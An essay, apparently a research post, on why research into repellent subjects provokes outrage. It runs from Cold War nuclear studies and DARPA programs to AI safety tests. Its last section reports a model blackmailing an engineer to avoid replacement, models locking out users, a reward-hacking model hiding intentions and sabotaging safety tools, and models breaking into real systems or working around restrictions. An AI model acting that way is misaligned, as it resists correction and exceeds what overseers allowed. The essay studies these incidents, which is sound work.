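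In his *Scientific American* review, James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn really existed (quoted in *Nuclear Philosopher*, Washington Examiner, 2005), to which Kahn joked that he had responded by gaining ten pounds.

Kahn replied seriously in a second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. In an extract, *In Defense of Thinking* (Kahn, 1962), he distinguished three demands: that nobody should think about nuclear war in detail, that only the government should do so, and that nobody should publish the results.

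He answered the first demand by arguing that refusing to discuss an evil can protect it. Forced prostitution, he said, lasted longer in Victorian England partly because respectable people could not mention it. He admitted that it is often better not to think about something bad if thinking can't improve it, so his defence depends on the claim that studying nuclear war can make it less likely or less deadly. He compared the strategist to a surgeon, whom nobody expects to dwell on the patient's suffering during an operation.

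Kahn replied to those who wanted secrecy that when experts disagree, citizens in a democracy have to decide. He also warned that if people treat detached analysis as immoral, specialists will withdraw into private discussions, and the public will know less and be "more likely to be outraged" when it hears those discussions. Something close to this happened after Congress closed Poindexter's office.

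Kahn's reply is convincing against people who wanted no one to study the subject, but it doesn't show that his own conclusions were right. The historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi thinks some of his critics slandered him, but also that he played down how little scientists knew about life after a nuclear war. The Washington Examiner's reviewer considers the second point unfair, because Kahn openly discussed the gaps in his analysis. The comparison with surgery is also weaker than it looks, because patients normally agree to an operation and the people whose deaths Kahn was estimating hadn't agreed to anything.

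Kahn conceded more to a gentler critic, William Lee Miller, who had called his book *On Thermonuclear War* amoral rather than immoral. In a magazine letter of the same title, Kahn agreed that a technical approach was not enough and that the subject needed both "dispassionate research" and "humane concern". But he thought awe was the worst state of mind for doing the research.

Kahn's bluntness damaged his reputation. In 1965 The New York Review of Books described him as Dr. Strangelove, after the mad scientist in Stanley Kubrick's film. But the Washington Examiner counts him among the most influential nuclear strategists. In *Closed System*, a hostile review, Shuttleworth joked that casualties would be very low if everyone moved to the moon first, but accepted that civil defence could prevent total devastation.

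Kahn and Kecskemeti both worked for RAND and wrote about nuclear war within a few years of each other. Kecskemeti's sober history led to a federal ban, but Kahn's far more provocative book drew only bad reviews. The difference probably had more to do with politics than with what they wrote. In 1958 a senator was looking for evidence of weak defences, and no senator wanted to seem willing to surrender. Kahn told Americans how to fight and survive, which was easier to reconcile with patriotism. There was also no program to cancel once his book had been published.

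### Surveillance that outlasted its exposure

The National Security Agency's collection of telephone records continued for about two years after its exposure, despite the initial anger and although it had produced little. Project Maven is still running.

Both were already working programs, as was the Army's use of anthropologists. By contrast, the Policy Analysis Market had not opened, Camelot was still in planning, DEEP VZN had collected no samples, and the Disinformation Governance Board was at most a few months old. Total Information Awareness falls in between, since analysts already used parts of it, and those parts survived. One likely reason is that few people depend on a program that is still being planned, while an agency will fight to keep a tool it relies on.

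### The cases compared

In the table, T marks cases in which critics had a strong technical argument, and S marks cases in which they mostly objected to the subject. Unmarked cases were mainly disputes about who was doing the work or what they would use it for. "Villain" means someone critics targeted, fairly or not.

| Case | Time from exposure to cancellation | Secret before exposure? | Named villain | Organised defenders | Evidence of usefulness | What continued |
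|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender study, 1958 (S) | One week to the Senate's ban | Partly | None | A few senators | Untested | The book; the ban is still law |
| Kahn's books, from 1960 (S) | Never cancelled | No | Kahn | Kahn himself | Hard to test | His writing and influence |
| Project Camelot, 1965 | 24 days from the ambassador's cable | No, but Nutini hid the sponsor | Nutini | Its researchers, mostly afterwards | None yet | Similar research, with more secrecy |
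| Total Information Awareness, 2002–03 (T) | Over 10 months | No | Poindexter | DARPA | Doubtful for broad searches, better for tracing known suspects | Most tools, under new names |
| Policy Analysis Market, 2003 (S) | One day | No | Poindexter | Almost none in time | None yet; later forecasting projects did well | Private markets and later government research |
| NSA telephone records, 2013 (T) | About two years | Yes | None | Intelligence agencies | Very little | Searches for particular suspects |
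| Project Maven, 2018 | About three months to Google's decision; program never cancelled | Google's role was | None | The Pentagon | Saves labour; effect on mistaken strikes unknown | The whole program |
| DEEP VZN, 2021–23 (T) | About 19 months from the senators' first letter | No | None | The university and its partners | Earlier work helped with outbreaks; prevention unproven | Virus research at other agencies |
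| Disinformation Governance Board, 2022 | Weeks to suspension, about four months to the end | Briefly | Jankowicz | The department | None yet | The department's work on disinformation |

In every case, some related work continued. In three cases, the cancellation also removed or weakened something that might have protected the public. Total Information Awareness lost its privacy research, research in Camelot's field became somewhat less open, and the Disinformation Governance Board may have lost the chance to set limits on its own department. DEEP VZN is a partial exception, because its critics could reasonably say that ending the program protected the public.

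The Policy Analysis Market and Camelot ended on the day of a congressional hearing, and the surrender ban passed within a week. In all three cases, this happened before anyone had carefully checked the accusations. The cases marked T took much longer, from ten months to two years. This may be because technical arguments take time to make and answer, but the programs also differed in size and in how much agencies wanted them.

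The other features have clear counterexamples. Programs could collapse without being secret. Most of the cancelled ones were public, and critics found their best material in the programs' own documents. Secrecy did not always lead to collapse either, as the telephone program and Maven show. Openness did not cause the collapses by itself, and Camelot shows the danger of lying about a sponsor.

Of the five cancelled programs in the table that had barely started or were still prototypes, four had a named villain. But DEEP VZN ended without one, and Kahn was a more famous villain than any of them except perhaps Poindexter. Organised defenders did not save DEEP VZN, whose researchers met the staff of several members of Congress and believed they could answer their concerns. Evidence of usefulness is also a poor guide to which programs survived. The telephone program had very little such evidence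 and lasted two years, while DEEP VZN never began, even though earlier work had produced some benefits.

### Why so few cases cannot establish causes

The cases in the table are famous ones, chosen because they ended dramatically or survived in an interesting way. Suppose 200 programs met public anger, half of them had a hated leader, and officials cancelled ten programs in each half. A hated leader then made no difference. But if journalists wrote about eight of the ten cancelled programs with hated leaders and only two of the ten without, 80% of the famous cancellations would involve a hated leader. Programs that stayed secret are missing from the table, so it can't show how often secrecy prevents outrage.

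Cancelled programs may also share a feature by coincidence. If half of all programs have a feature by chance, there is a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, probability that five cancelled programs all have it. But someone who checks six unrelated features of this kind has a 1 − (31/32)⁶ ≈ 17% chance of finding at least one that all five share. The observation that new programs are easier to cancel deserves particular caution because it came from looking at the cases, not from a prediction made beforehand.

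The features also overlap. Poindexter's reputation, a hostile Congress and a lack of powerful defenders all affected the Policy Analysis Market, and comparing nine cases cannot separate their effects. Some entries in the table depend on judgement. Another researcher might count the Wuhan Institute of Virology as DEEP VZN's villain, or say that the surrender uproar did not cancel anything.

A better test would start from a complete list, such as every research program that DARPA funded over 20 years. Researchers would record each program's features before looking up what happened to it, then compare programs that did and did not draw public anger, and programs that did and did not survive. Even that list would leave out classified programs, which are the most likely to have avoided public anger by staying hidden.

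## Why does studying a terrible outcome offend people, and does information help?

A question can offend people even if nobody acts on the answer. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock give the example of asking people how much money their children or their loyalty to their country are worth. Most people find such questions insulting as well as hard to answer. Experiments by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, suggest that officials may lose public approval just by thinking carefully about a repellent idea. The evidence that information reduces the anger is weaker.

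### The hospital administrator

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls a value sacred if a community thinks it wrong even to compare it with ordinary things. Weighing a life against money is a taboo trade-off, while weighing one life against another is a tragic one, which people find painful but not shameful.

In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who ran a hospital and had to decide whether to give a liver transplant to Johnny, a five-year-old who needed one. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1,000,000 that the hospital could spend on equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic version, there was only one liver, and a six-year-old boy needed it just as badly. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and took a long time. The researchers combined readers' ratings of his decision,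 such as how immoral or unfair it was, into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

| Robert's decision | Made quickly | Made after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money instead of saving Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Chose between two boys (average) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers thought better of Robert when he took his time choosing between the two boys, but worse of him when he took his time choosing between Johnny and the money. In the second case, he mainly lost the credit he would have had for saving Johnny at once. His score of 3.43 was below the middle of the scale and close to his score for agonising over the two boys, so it does not show that readers condemned him just for deliberating.

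This may have been rational. Someone who takes a long time to choose a child over a million dollars has probably come close to choosing the money. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that readers thought the decision was close and worried that the decision-maker would choose differently next time.

The result may help explain why nobody reviewed the Policy Analysis Market before ending it. An official who immediately cancels a program that offends people is like the Robert who saved Johnny without hesitating. An official who orders a review first may look worse, even if the review also leads to cancellation.

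In another experiment, the reaction depended on politics. Students from campus political groups rated ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and purchases that American law mostly forbids, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. The forbidden purchases averaged 4.48 for outrage, compared with 2.68 for the ordinary ones. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were all angry about the forbidden purchases, but libertarians hardly minded them, though only 12 students were classed as libertarians. The result fits the libertarian magazine *Reason*'s defence of the Policy Analysis Market.

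Students who were angrier about these purchases also tended to be more willing to punish people who failed to oppose them, though the correlation was modest, at around 0.3. If senators expected this kind of punishment, that would help explain why some of them voted in 1958 to ban surrender studies even though they disliked the ban.

### Statistics and suppositions that people reject

A "forbidden base rate" is a statistic that would improve a prediction but that people think it wrong to use. Tetlock and colleagues studied this by telling 199 students about an insurance executive deciding whether to cover houses in six towns. Fires and break-ins damaged 10% of the houses each year in three of the towns, and fewer than 1% in the others. Some students also learned that 85% of the people in the high-risk towns were Black. Students with liberal views on race who learned this were the most likely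 to want the same price in every town. They did not dispute the statistics but thought it would be wrong to use them even if they were accurate.

In another experiment, 330 people set the price themselves for a homeowner in a high-risk neighbourhood. Some then learned that 70% of the people there were Black, and they could change their price. In this group, 27 of the 52 liberals lowered it, compared with 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. Liberals cut their prices by $190 on average, and everyone else by $22.

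A "heretical counterfactual" is a supposition about the past that contradicts a sacred belief. In an experiment with 225 students, some considered the suggestion that Jesus might have grown up without a father and had a different personality if Joseph had not believed the angel's message about Mary's child. Others considered the same reasoning about an ordinary person whose father had left. Christian fundamentalists scored 5.40 for outrage at the suppositions about the Bible and 3.31 for outrage at the ordinary ones. They objected to the idea that chance could have changed God's plan and had no special objection to the logic.

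### Which reaction fits which program

The Policy Analysis Market is closest to a taboo trade-off, because it would have let people make money from deaths. It doesn't fit exactly, because Robert could let a child die to save money, whereas a trader would not have decided whether a soldier lived. The market was more like the things on the students' list that nobody should buy or sell. If the money was what offended people, that may help explain why the intelligence agencies' later market, which paid only in points, caused no scandal.

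A data search uses forbidden base rates if it treats ethnicity or religion as a sign of terrorism, as Hank Asher's search did after 11 September. The ACLU made a broader objection to Total Information Awareness, that officials had no reason to suspect most of the people they would search. Tetlock and colleagues mention legal scholars who would keep statistics about groups out of trials for a similar reason. But many people were angry about the program because they did not want officials to see their purchases and prescriptions, and none of the three ideas explains that.

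The 1958 surrender study resembles a heretical counterfactual, although it concerned a possible future rather than the past. Asking when the United States should surrender means supposing that it could lose, and Senator Russell objected to supposing this even in theory.

Herman Kahn's books are a different case because he mostly compared wars that would kill more people with wars that would kill fewer. People in the experiment accepted this kind of choice, a tragic trade-off, more readily from someone who found it difficult. Kahn's detached manner and jokes may therefore have offended readers as much as his subject did.

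### How far the findings extend

In most of these experiments, American students in the 1990s read short stories and said how they felt. Direct replications are hard to find, but newer research on related questions suggests that the reactions are real and vary widely between people.

Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, asked people in the Netherlands to choose between health policies. Economists usually model such choices by giving each feature of a policy a weight and adding up the results:

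V = (weight on deaths × deaths) + (weight on cost × cost) + …

A person is expected to prefer the policy with the higher V. The researchers added a penalty only for policies that accepted more deaths than the alternative to save money, not for those that spent more money to save lives.

The researchers found this aversion in both of their experiments, on health insurance and organ transplants, though it was strong in some groups and absent in others. In one experiment, the usual model's estimate of what people would pay to save one more patient was about 3.5 times the new model's, apparently because the usual model counted dislike of the trade as a higher value placed on life. The results also suggest that many people will trade lives against money if they have to, even though they dislike it.

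*Morality of mentality and culture* (Wormley, Moon and colleagues, 2025) repeated an older study of whether people condemn immoral thoughts as much as immoral acts. American Protestants did, but Jews did not. Americans generally judged immoral thoughts less harshly than people of the same religion in other countries did. So a study of a repellent subject might cause outrage in one country and little reaction in another.

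### Objecting to a test of two acceptable policies

People sometimes object to research even when its subject isn't repellent. In an example described in Nautilus, Michelle Meyer and her colleagues asked people about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow safety rules. The director could print the rules on every doctor's badge, hang posters of them in every room, or randomly assign patients to doctors with either the badges or the posters and compare infection rates. People generally thought the comparison was the least appropriate choice. The team found similar results in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, according to MindBlog's *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them* (2019).

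Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) disagreed, arguing in *Experimentation Aversion* that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worse of its two policies. Suppose half of the public rates badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half does the reverse. Each policy then averages 3. But the experiment uses both policies, so everyone dislikes part of it and may rate it 1. The experiment then looks much less popular than either policy, even though nobody objects to experimenting. When the researchers corrected the analysis of seven of Meyer's nine scenarios, the effect disappeared in all seven.

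To settle the matter, researchers need to know what each person thinks of both policies and of the experiment. Meyer's team collected this information in a follow-up, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), and still found people who approved of both policies but not of testing them. The effect therefore seems real, but the earlier studies probably exaggerated it.

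This suggests another reason research can be unpopular, although none of it is about terrorism or war. A director who runs a test admits to not knowing which policy is better, and treats patients differently without asking them. Simply picking a policy would make that ignorance less obvious, even though the director might know just as little.

### Did better-informed journalists like the market more?

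If outrage came mostly from ignorance, it should fade as people learn more. Robin Hanson, who helped design the Policy Analysis Market, looked for evidence of this in the press. Hanson (2005), in *The informed press favored the Policy Analysis Market*, used 396 articles and broadcasts about the market. Independent raters scored how favourable each one was on a seven-point scale. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that a journalist was well informed:

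- The article mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge of the market.
- It appeared long after the uproar.
- It was long.
- It was a news report, not an opinion piece.
- The publication was prestigious.
- The publication came out less often, as a monthly magazine does.

Each of these signs predicted a more favourable article. Hanson's statistical model combined them and predicted that a 2,000-word news article in a prestigious monthly, published 100 days after the uproar and mentioning an insider, would be solidly favourable (*terrorism futures*). Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, wrote in *Terrorism Betting Markets* (Bet On It) that the most natural interpretation was that journalists liked the market more when they knew more about it.

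That is possible, but other explanations fit the same pattern. Most of the people with firsthand knowledge had worked on the market, so an article that mentioned one of them was likely to include a defence of the market. Journalists who already liked the idea also had more reason to look for these people.

The effect of time is also hard to interpret. Suppose 100 hostile journalists and 20 sympathetic ones write about the market in the first week, and three months later only five hostile and 15 sympathetic ones are still writing about it. The share of favourable articles rises from 17% to 75%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Something like this is plausible, because the critics had won and so had little reason to keep writing.

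The signs can also misclassify individual authors. Joseph Stiglitz's critical article was a short opinion piece in a daily newspaper, published two days after the cancellation, so it would count as poorly informed on most of Hanson's measures, but its economic arguments were serious. Another economist, Hal Varian, published "A Good Idea With Bad Press" on the same day, according to Hanson's list, *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*. Varian's article would score about as badly, although he was on Hanson's side.

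Hanson also had an obvious stake in the result. He sensibly used independent raters, but he still chose the measures of knowledge and interpreted them. His conclusion that government policy on the market reflected "the uninformed position" is too strong, because articles can differ for moral reasons as well as factual ones. Learning about the limit on bets should reassure someone who fears that terrorists will get rich, but it does not answer Senator Dorgan's moral objection.

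Experiments are better evidence because researchers can change what people know and keep everything else the same. Tetlock surveyed people about markets in organs and adoption rights, which about 90% opposed, according to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*. People softened their opposition to organ sales if he could convince them that the sales would save lives, that poor patients would get help to buy organs, and that poverty would not force anyone to sell one. The first condition is information about benefits, but the other two are protections for poor people, so the experiment suggests that making a proposal fairer may help, as well as explaining it better.

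General education seems to help less. Meyer's team found that people with more schooling and scientific knowledge objected to experiments about as much as everyone else.

### Hazard and outrage

Peter Sandman, an American risk communication adviser, offered a well-known explanation of why facts often fail to calm people. In *Responding to Community Outrage* (1993), he defined hazard as the harm that something is likely to do, and outrage as everything else about it that upsets people. His formula was "Risk = Hazard + Outrage". The formula is a slogan that nobody can calculate, but it explains how a small danger can cause a large protest. Outrage in his sense includes fear and resentment as well as moral anger, and it may be too weak to make officials act.

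Sandman listed twelve main factors:

| People tend to be calmer if the risk is | People tend to be more upset if it is |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | Imposed on them |
| Natural | Industrial |
| Familiar | Exotic |
| Not memorable | Memorable |
| Not dreaded | Dreaded |
| Spread out over time | Catastrophic |
| Knowable | Unknowable |
| Under their own control | Under someone else's control |
| Fair | Unfair |
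| Morally neutral | Morally significant |
| Explained by people they trust | Explained by people they distrust |
| Managed by people who listen | Managed by people who do not |

Total Information Awareness did badly on many of these factors. People could not choose to leave their records out, outsiders could not check how the system worked, and many people distrusted Poindexter. The contract on Yasser Arafat's assassination made the Policy Analysis Market memorable, and the market's subject was dreaded and morally significant. DARPA defended the market on the accuracy of its prices, which addressed none of these factors.

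Some critics of Sandman, who advised companies as well as governments, worry that his methods can calm people without making them safer. Some factors on his list, such as whether a risk is memorable or exotic, don't make the risk worse. But others, such as officials imposing a risk unfairly and ignoring complaints, are faults in how the officials act, and people are right to object to them.

### What anger can tell officials

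Anger can therefore draw attention to something a calculation leaves out, especially who bears a risk without agreeing to it. In the insurance experiment, the statistics correctly showed which towns had more fires and break-ins, but not whether a careful homeowner should pay more because of where they live. Tetlock and colleagues thought the liberals mainly wanted to avoid harming a group that had already suffered discrimination. A company may still need to charge more where it pays more claims, but the disagreement is about fairness, and the liberals had not misunderstood the numbers.

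The risk of Total Information Awareness fell on innocent people whom a search might wrongly flag. People did not need to understand data mining to notice that nobody had asked for their consent, and they questioned the program before officials took specific action on privacy.

Anger is a poor guide to the size of a harm. People could reasonably object to strangers betting on soldiers' deaths, since the soldiers had not agreed to it. But the bets were too small to put the soldiers in much more danger, though many critics thought otherwise. The anger over the 1958 surrender study may have protected nobody, since knowing how to stop a nuclear war could save lives.

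Officials can learn what people object to by changing a proposal and seeing whether the opposition changes. The softer opposition to organ sales suggests that some of the original anger was about the treatment of poor people. If people stay just as angry whatever protections officials add, they probably object to the activity itself. Their objection may still be right, but more facts about the risks are unlikely to answer it.

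## Which AI safety work could provoke the same reaction?

Secret experiments on people and the monitoring of private conversations are probably the AI safety work most likely to provoke public anger. Both have already caused scandals. Tests in which an AI model behaves badly also alarm people, but many of those people want more testing.

People can be angry at the test itself, at the danger it revealed, or at the company for building the system. Cancelling the test satisfies only the first group. Critics of the Policy Analysis Market objected to the market itself, so cancelling it removed what offended them. But if a test shows that a model will resort to blackmail, cancelling the test doesn't make the model any safer.

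### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers study how well AI can change people's minds because that ability could be used to spread propaganda. People are likely to object when researchers test it on them without telling them.

A team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, from November 2024 to March 2025. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's short summary of its findings, reports that AI models wrote replies to 1,061 posts. For some of these posts, another model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

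| Who wrote the reply | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Human users | 2.7% |
| AI trained on the forum's past successful replies | 9.0% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that also had guesses about the author | 18.0% |

The AI replies did far better than the average human reply and better than nearly all of the forum's regular commenters, so careless human replies do not explain the whole gap. But a delta is easy to give, and nobody checked whether the users' opinions had changed. The researchers also had to discard more than half of the posts because someone later deleted them. The guesses about each post's author, perhaps the most intrusive part of the study, made little difference. The gap between 16.8% and 18.0% is well within the margin of error.

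The forum's moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Some of the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had checked every comment for harmful content, and that telling users would have made the study impossible.

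The ethics committee at the researchers' university had advised them beforehand to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* also quotes the researchers' instructions to the model that profiled users. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

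The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit then announced that it would make legal demands. Within days the university said that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. The legal threat probably influenced them, since they had been ready to publish beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts and improved its software for detecting similar ones, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The ethics committee promised to conduct stricter reviews and to consult online communities before future experiments.

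The anger came too late to stop the experiment, so the public lost only the full paper. The summary is still available because Retraction Watch saved a copy before the researchers withdrew it, but other scientists have much less to check without the full paper.

People were angry at the test itself, not at research on persuasion in general, and most of that anger was justified. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, which involved no unwitting participants, and they said they were glad to help researchers who asked first. Such a test can't show how people respond in a live argument, so respecting consent does mean learning less. But deception caused much of the damage here, as it did in Project Camelot.

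### Staged blackmail

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on its testing of the model. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails saying that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values.

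The researchers had deliberately left the model no way to avoid replacement except blackmail. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. So the 84% figure doesn't estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The test is useful because a company needs to know what its model might do in a rare situation before a customer creates one by accident, but an outsider might object that the researchers designed the scenario to produce blackmail and then publicized the result.

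A second finding caused more anger. In some tests, the model could run commands on a computer, was told to "take initiative" and found serious wrongdoing by its user. It often responded by locking the user out or emailing the press and the police. When the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman described this on X, one software developer asked the company in capital letters whether it had lost its mind, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities*. Another said he would never give the model access to his computer. Many critics assumed that Anthropic had designed its product to inform on users. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour did not occur in normal use.

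The critics were wrong about that, but they had some reason to worry. Anthropic itself warned that the model might act on incomplete or misleading information and advised users to be careful with such instructions.

Most of this anger was about the danger the tests revealed, or was aimed at Anthropic for building such a model. People paid less attention to a better reason to be angry at the company, which was that it released the final version without results from Apollo Research's tests on it. Apollo, an outside group that Anthropic had hired, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic thought the main cause was that the early version obeyed harmful instructions too readily, and believed it had since corrected this.

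The uproar stopped only Bowman's post. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, worried that other companies would disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Her examples don't show this, because both came before the uproar. OpenAI had released a model without a system card, and Google had published one weeks late. Companies have continued to publish embarrassing results since, although nobody can count the ones they have withheld.

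Anthropic later concluded that the blackmail in its tests came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and it says that newer models no longer blackmail, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. In a later research post, Anthropic more cautiously reports "substantial progress". If this explanation is right, publishing frightening tests carries a risk besides public anger, because the published text can end up in the training data of later models. The system card describes a possible case, in which early versions of Claude Opus 4 stated goals that seemed to reflect published transcripts from an earlier study of deceptive models.

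### Models that researchers train to misbehave

Model organisms could provoke a simpler complaint, that researchers are deliberately making dangerous AI. Kevin Esvelt objected to hunting for pandemic viruses on similar grounds, arguing that the search could create the danger it was meant to prevent. The complaint about model organisms is weak when the model is small and stays in a laboratory, but it gets stronger as models become more capable, because a mistake or theft would do more harm.

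The press can easily make an experimental model sound like a product. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model that learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had taught it to do these things. IBTimes UK covered the study in *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, whose headline said that "AI" had hidden dangerous intent 70% of the time. Someone who read only the headline might think it described the Claude they use at work. Even so, no public campaign seems to have ended a study of this kind.

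### Tests of help with weapons, violence and hacking

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers have to ask it for that help. If it refuses, they learn little about what help it could give, and criminals may find ways around its refusals. So Anthropic also tested a version of Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards. In one test, the company asked for detailed instructions for synthesising influenza.

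Outsiders may be alarmed that a company tests a model by removing its safeguards and asking it for dangerous information. Their strongest objection is that someone could steal and use the answers or the unprotected model. But if the company didn't run the test, the model would still contain that information, and the public would know less about the risk.

Outsiders can run similar tests without attracting the blame. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN's investigators questioned ten popular chatbots while posing as people interested in committing violence, including school shootings and knife attacks. DeepSeek ended a conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The article's title criticises the chatbots, not the testers. If a company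 had published the same conversation with its own product, it would have had to defend both the test and the product.

Tests of hacking have gone wrong more seriously. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that several models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during pre-release tests. The test environment was still connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

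Anthropic then tested whether the model had simply believed that everything was a simulation. It edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 still attacked them. Anthropic says the models never went beyond trying to solve their exercises, never hid what they had done and in some cases tried to stop. It published the transcript so that others could study it.

People whose systems the models entered could reasonably object to the tests as well as to the models. DARPA's market might have caused harm if it had opened, but in these tests, which were meant to measure the risk of break-ins, the models broke into real systems.

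### The false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, an older Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was doing an exercise that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's form and indicated that it might have information about a case.

The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than 11 weeks later. They found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In a statement, the police said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They were angry at the company for letting this happen. The exercise had no repellent subject,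 unlike the blackmail scenario.

Anthropic described the tip and similar incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It also changed its training, briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies and notified each agency.

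The company therefore stopped the risky practice on its own initiative, before the public had much time to react, though it may have expected trouble. Without live websites, Anthropic's evaluations may miss the sort of behaviour that caused the problem, because models can behave differently when they recognise an artificial setting. Anthropic named this in the 2025 system card as a major risk of its staged tests. But strangers had not agreed to take part, so accepting some loss of realism seems reasonable until the company can keep its models from sending forms to real agencies.

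### Reading conversations and failing to report them

Usage monitoring has already made people angry. In August 2025 OpenAI said in a blog post that it scanned conversations for signs that users were planning to harm others. It sent suspicious ones to human reviewers, who could ban the user or, if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, tell the police. Al-Sibai collected the reactions in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some people feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse. Others expected governments to press for monitoring of more kinds of speech, as the ACLU had predicted for Total Information Awareness. A public defender worried about lawyers who have to write about crimes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the same kind of privacy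 as those with a doctor or lawyer.

Six months later, people complained that OpenAI had not called the police. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar allegedly killed eight people, six of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities and decided that the conversations did not meet the company's standard for an imminent threat. They banned the account instead, according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

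OpenAI made this decision about two months before the August uproar, so it can't have been reacting to the uproar. The company may still have expected complaints about privacy.

Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, claiming that one phone call to the police could have prevented the killings (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has ruled on that claim, which would depend on what the police could lawfully have done eight months before the attack. The province's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chats (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In October the company challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents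 about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

The two complaints are compatible. Someone can object to a company reading millions of conversations under rules it wrote itself, and also think that employees who read an alarming one should act on it. But a looser rule for calling the police would make the first complaint more serious, because real threats are rare and the company would report more harmless people.

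ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026). Suppose 800 of them are planning an attack, and the software catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000. It would flag 720 plotters and about 80,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flagged user in 100 would be dangerous. Human reviewers could clear most of the innocent users, but only by reading their private conversations. If the reviewers wrongly reported 5% of the innocent people flagged, the police would receive about 4,000 false reports.

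These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has better evidence than Poindexter would have had. A person who describes an attack in their own words gives more reason for suspicion than one who buys a one-way ticket. But novelists and frightened teenagers also write about violence, and a reviewer may not be able to tell them apart from someone planning an attack.

Neither wave of anger seems to have stopped any monitoring, and the second is likely to increase it. Canada's justice minister told OpenAI that the government would make changes if the company did not make them quickly. Eby wants a national standard for when AI companies must alert the police. The public has lost little knowledge, but it hasn't seen the chats, so it can't judge whether the employees made a reasonable mistake or an obvious one.

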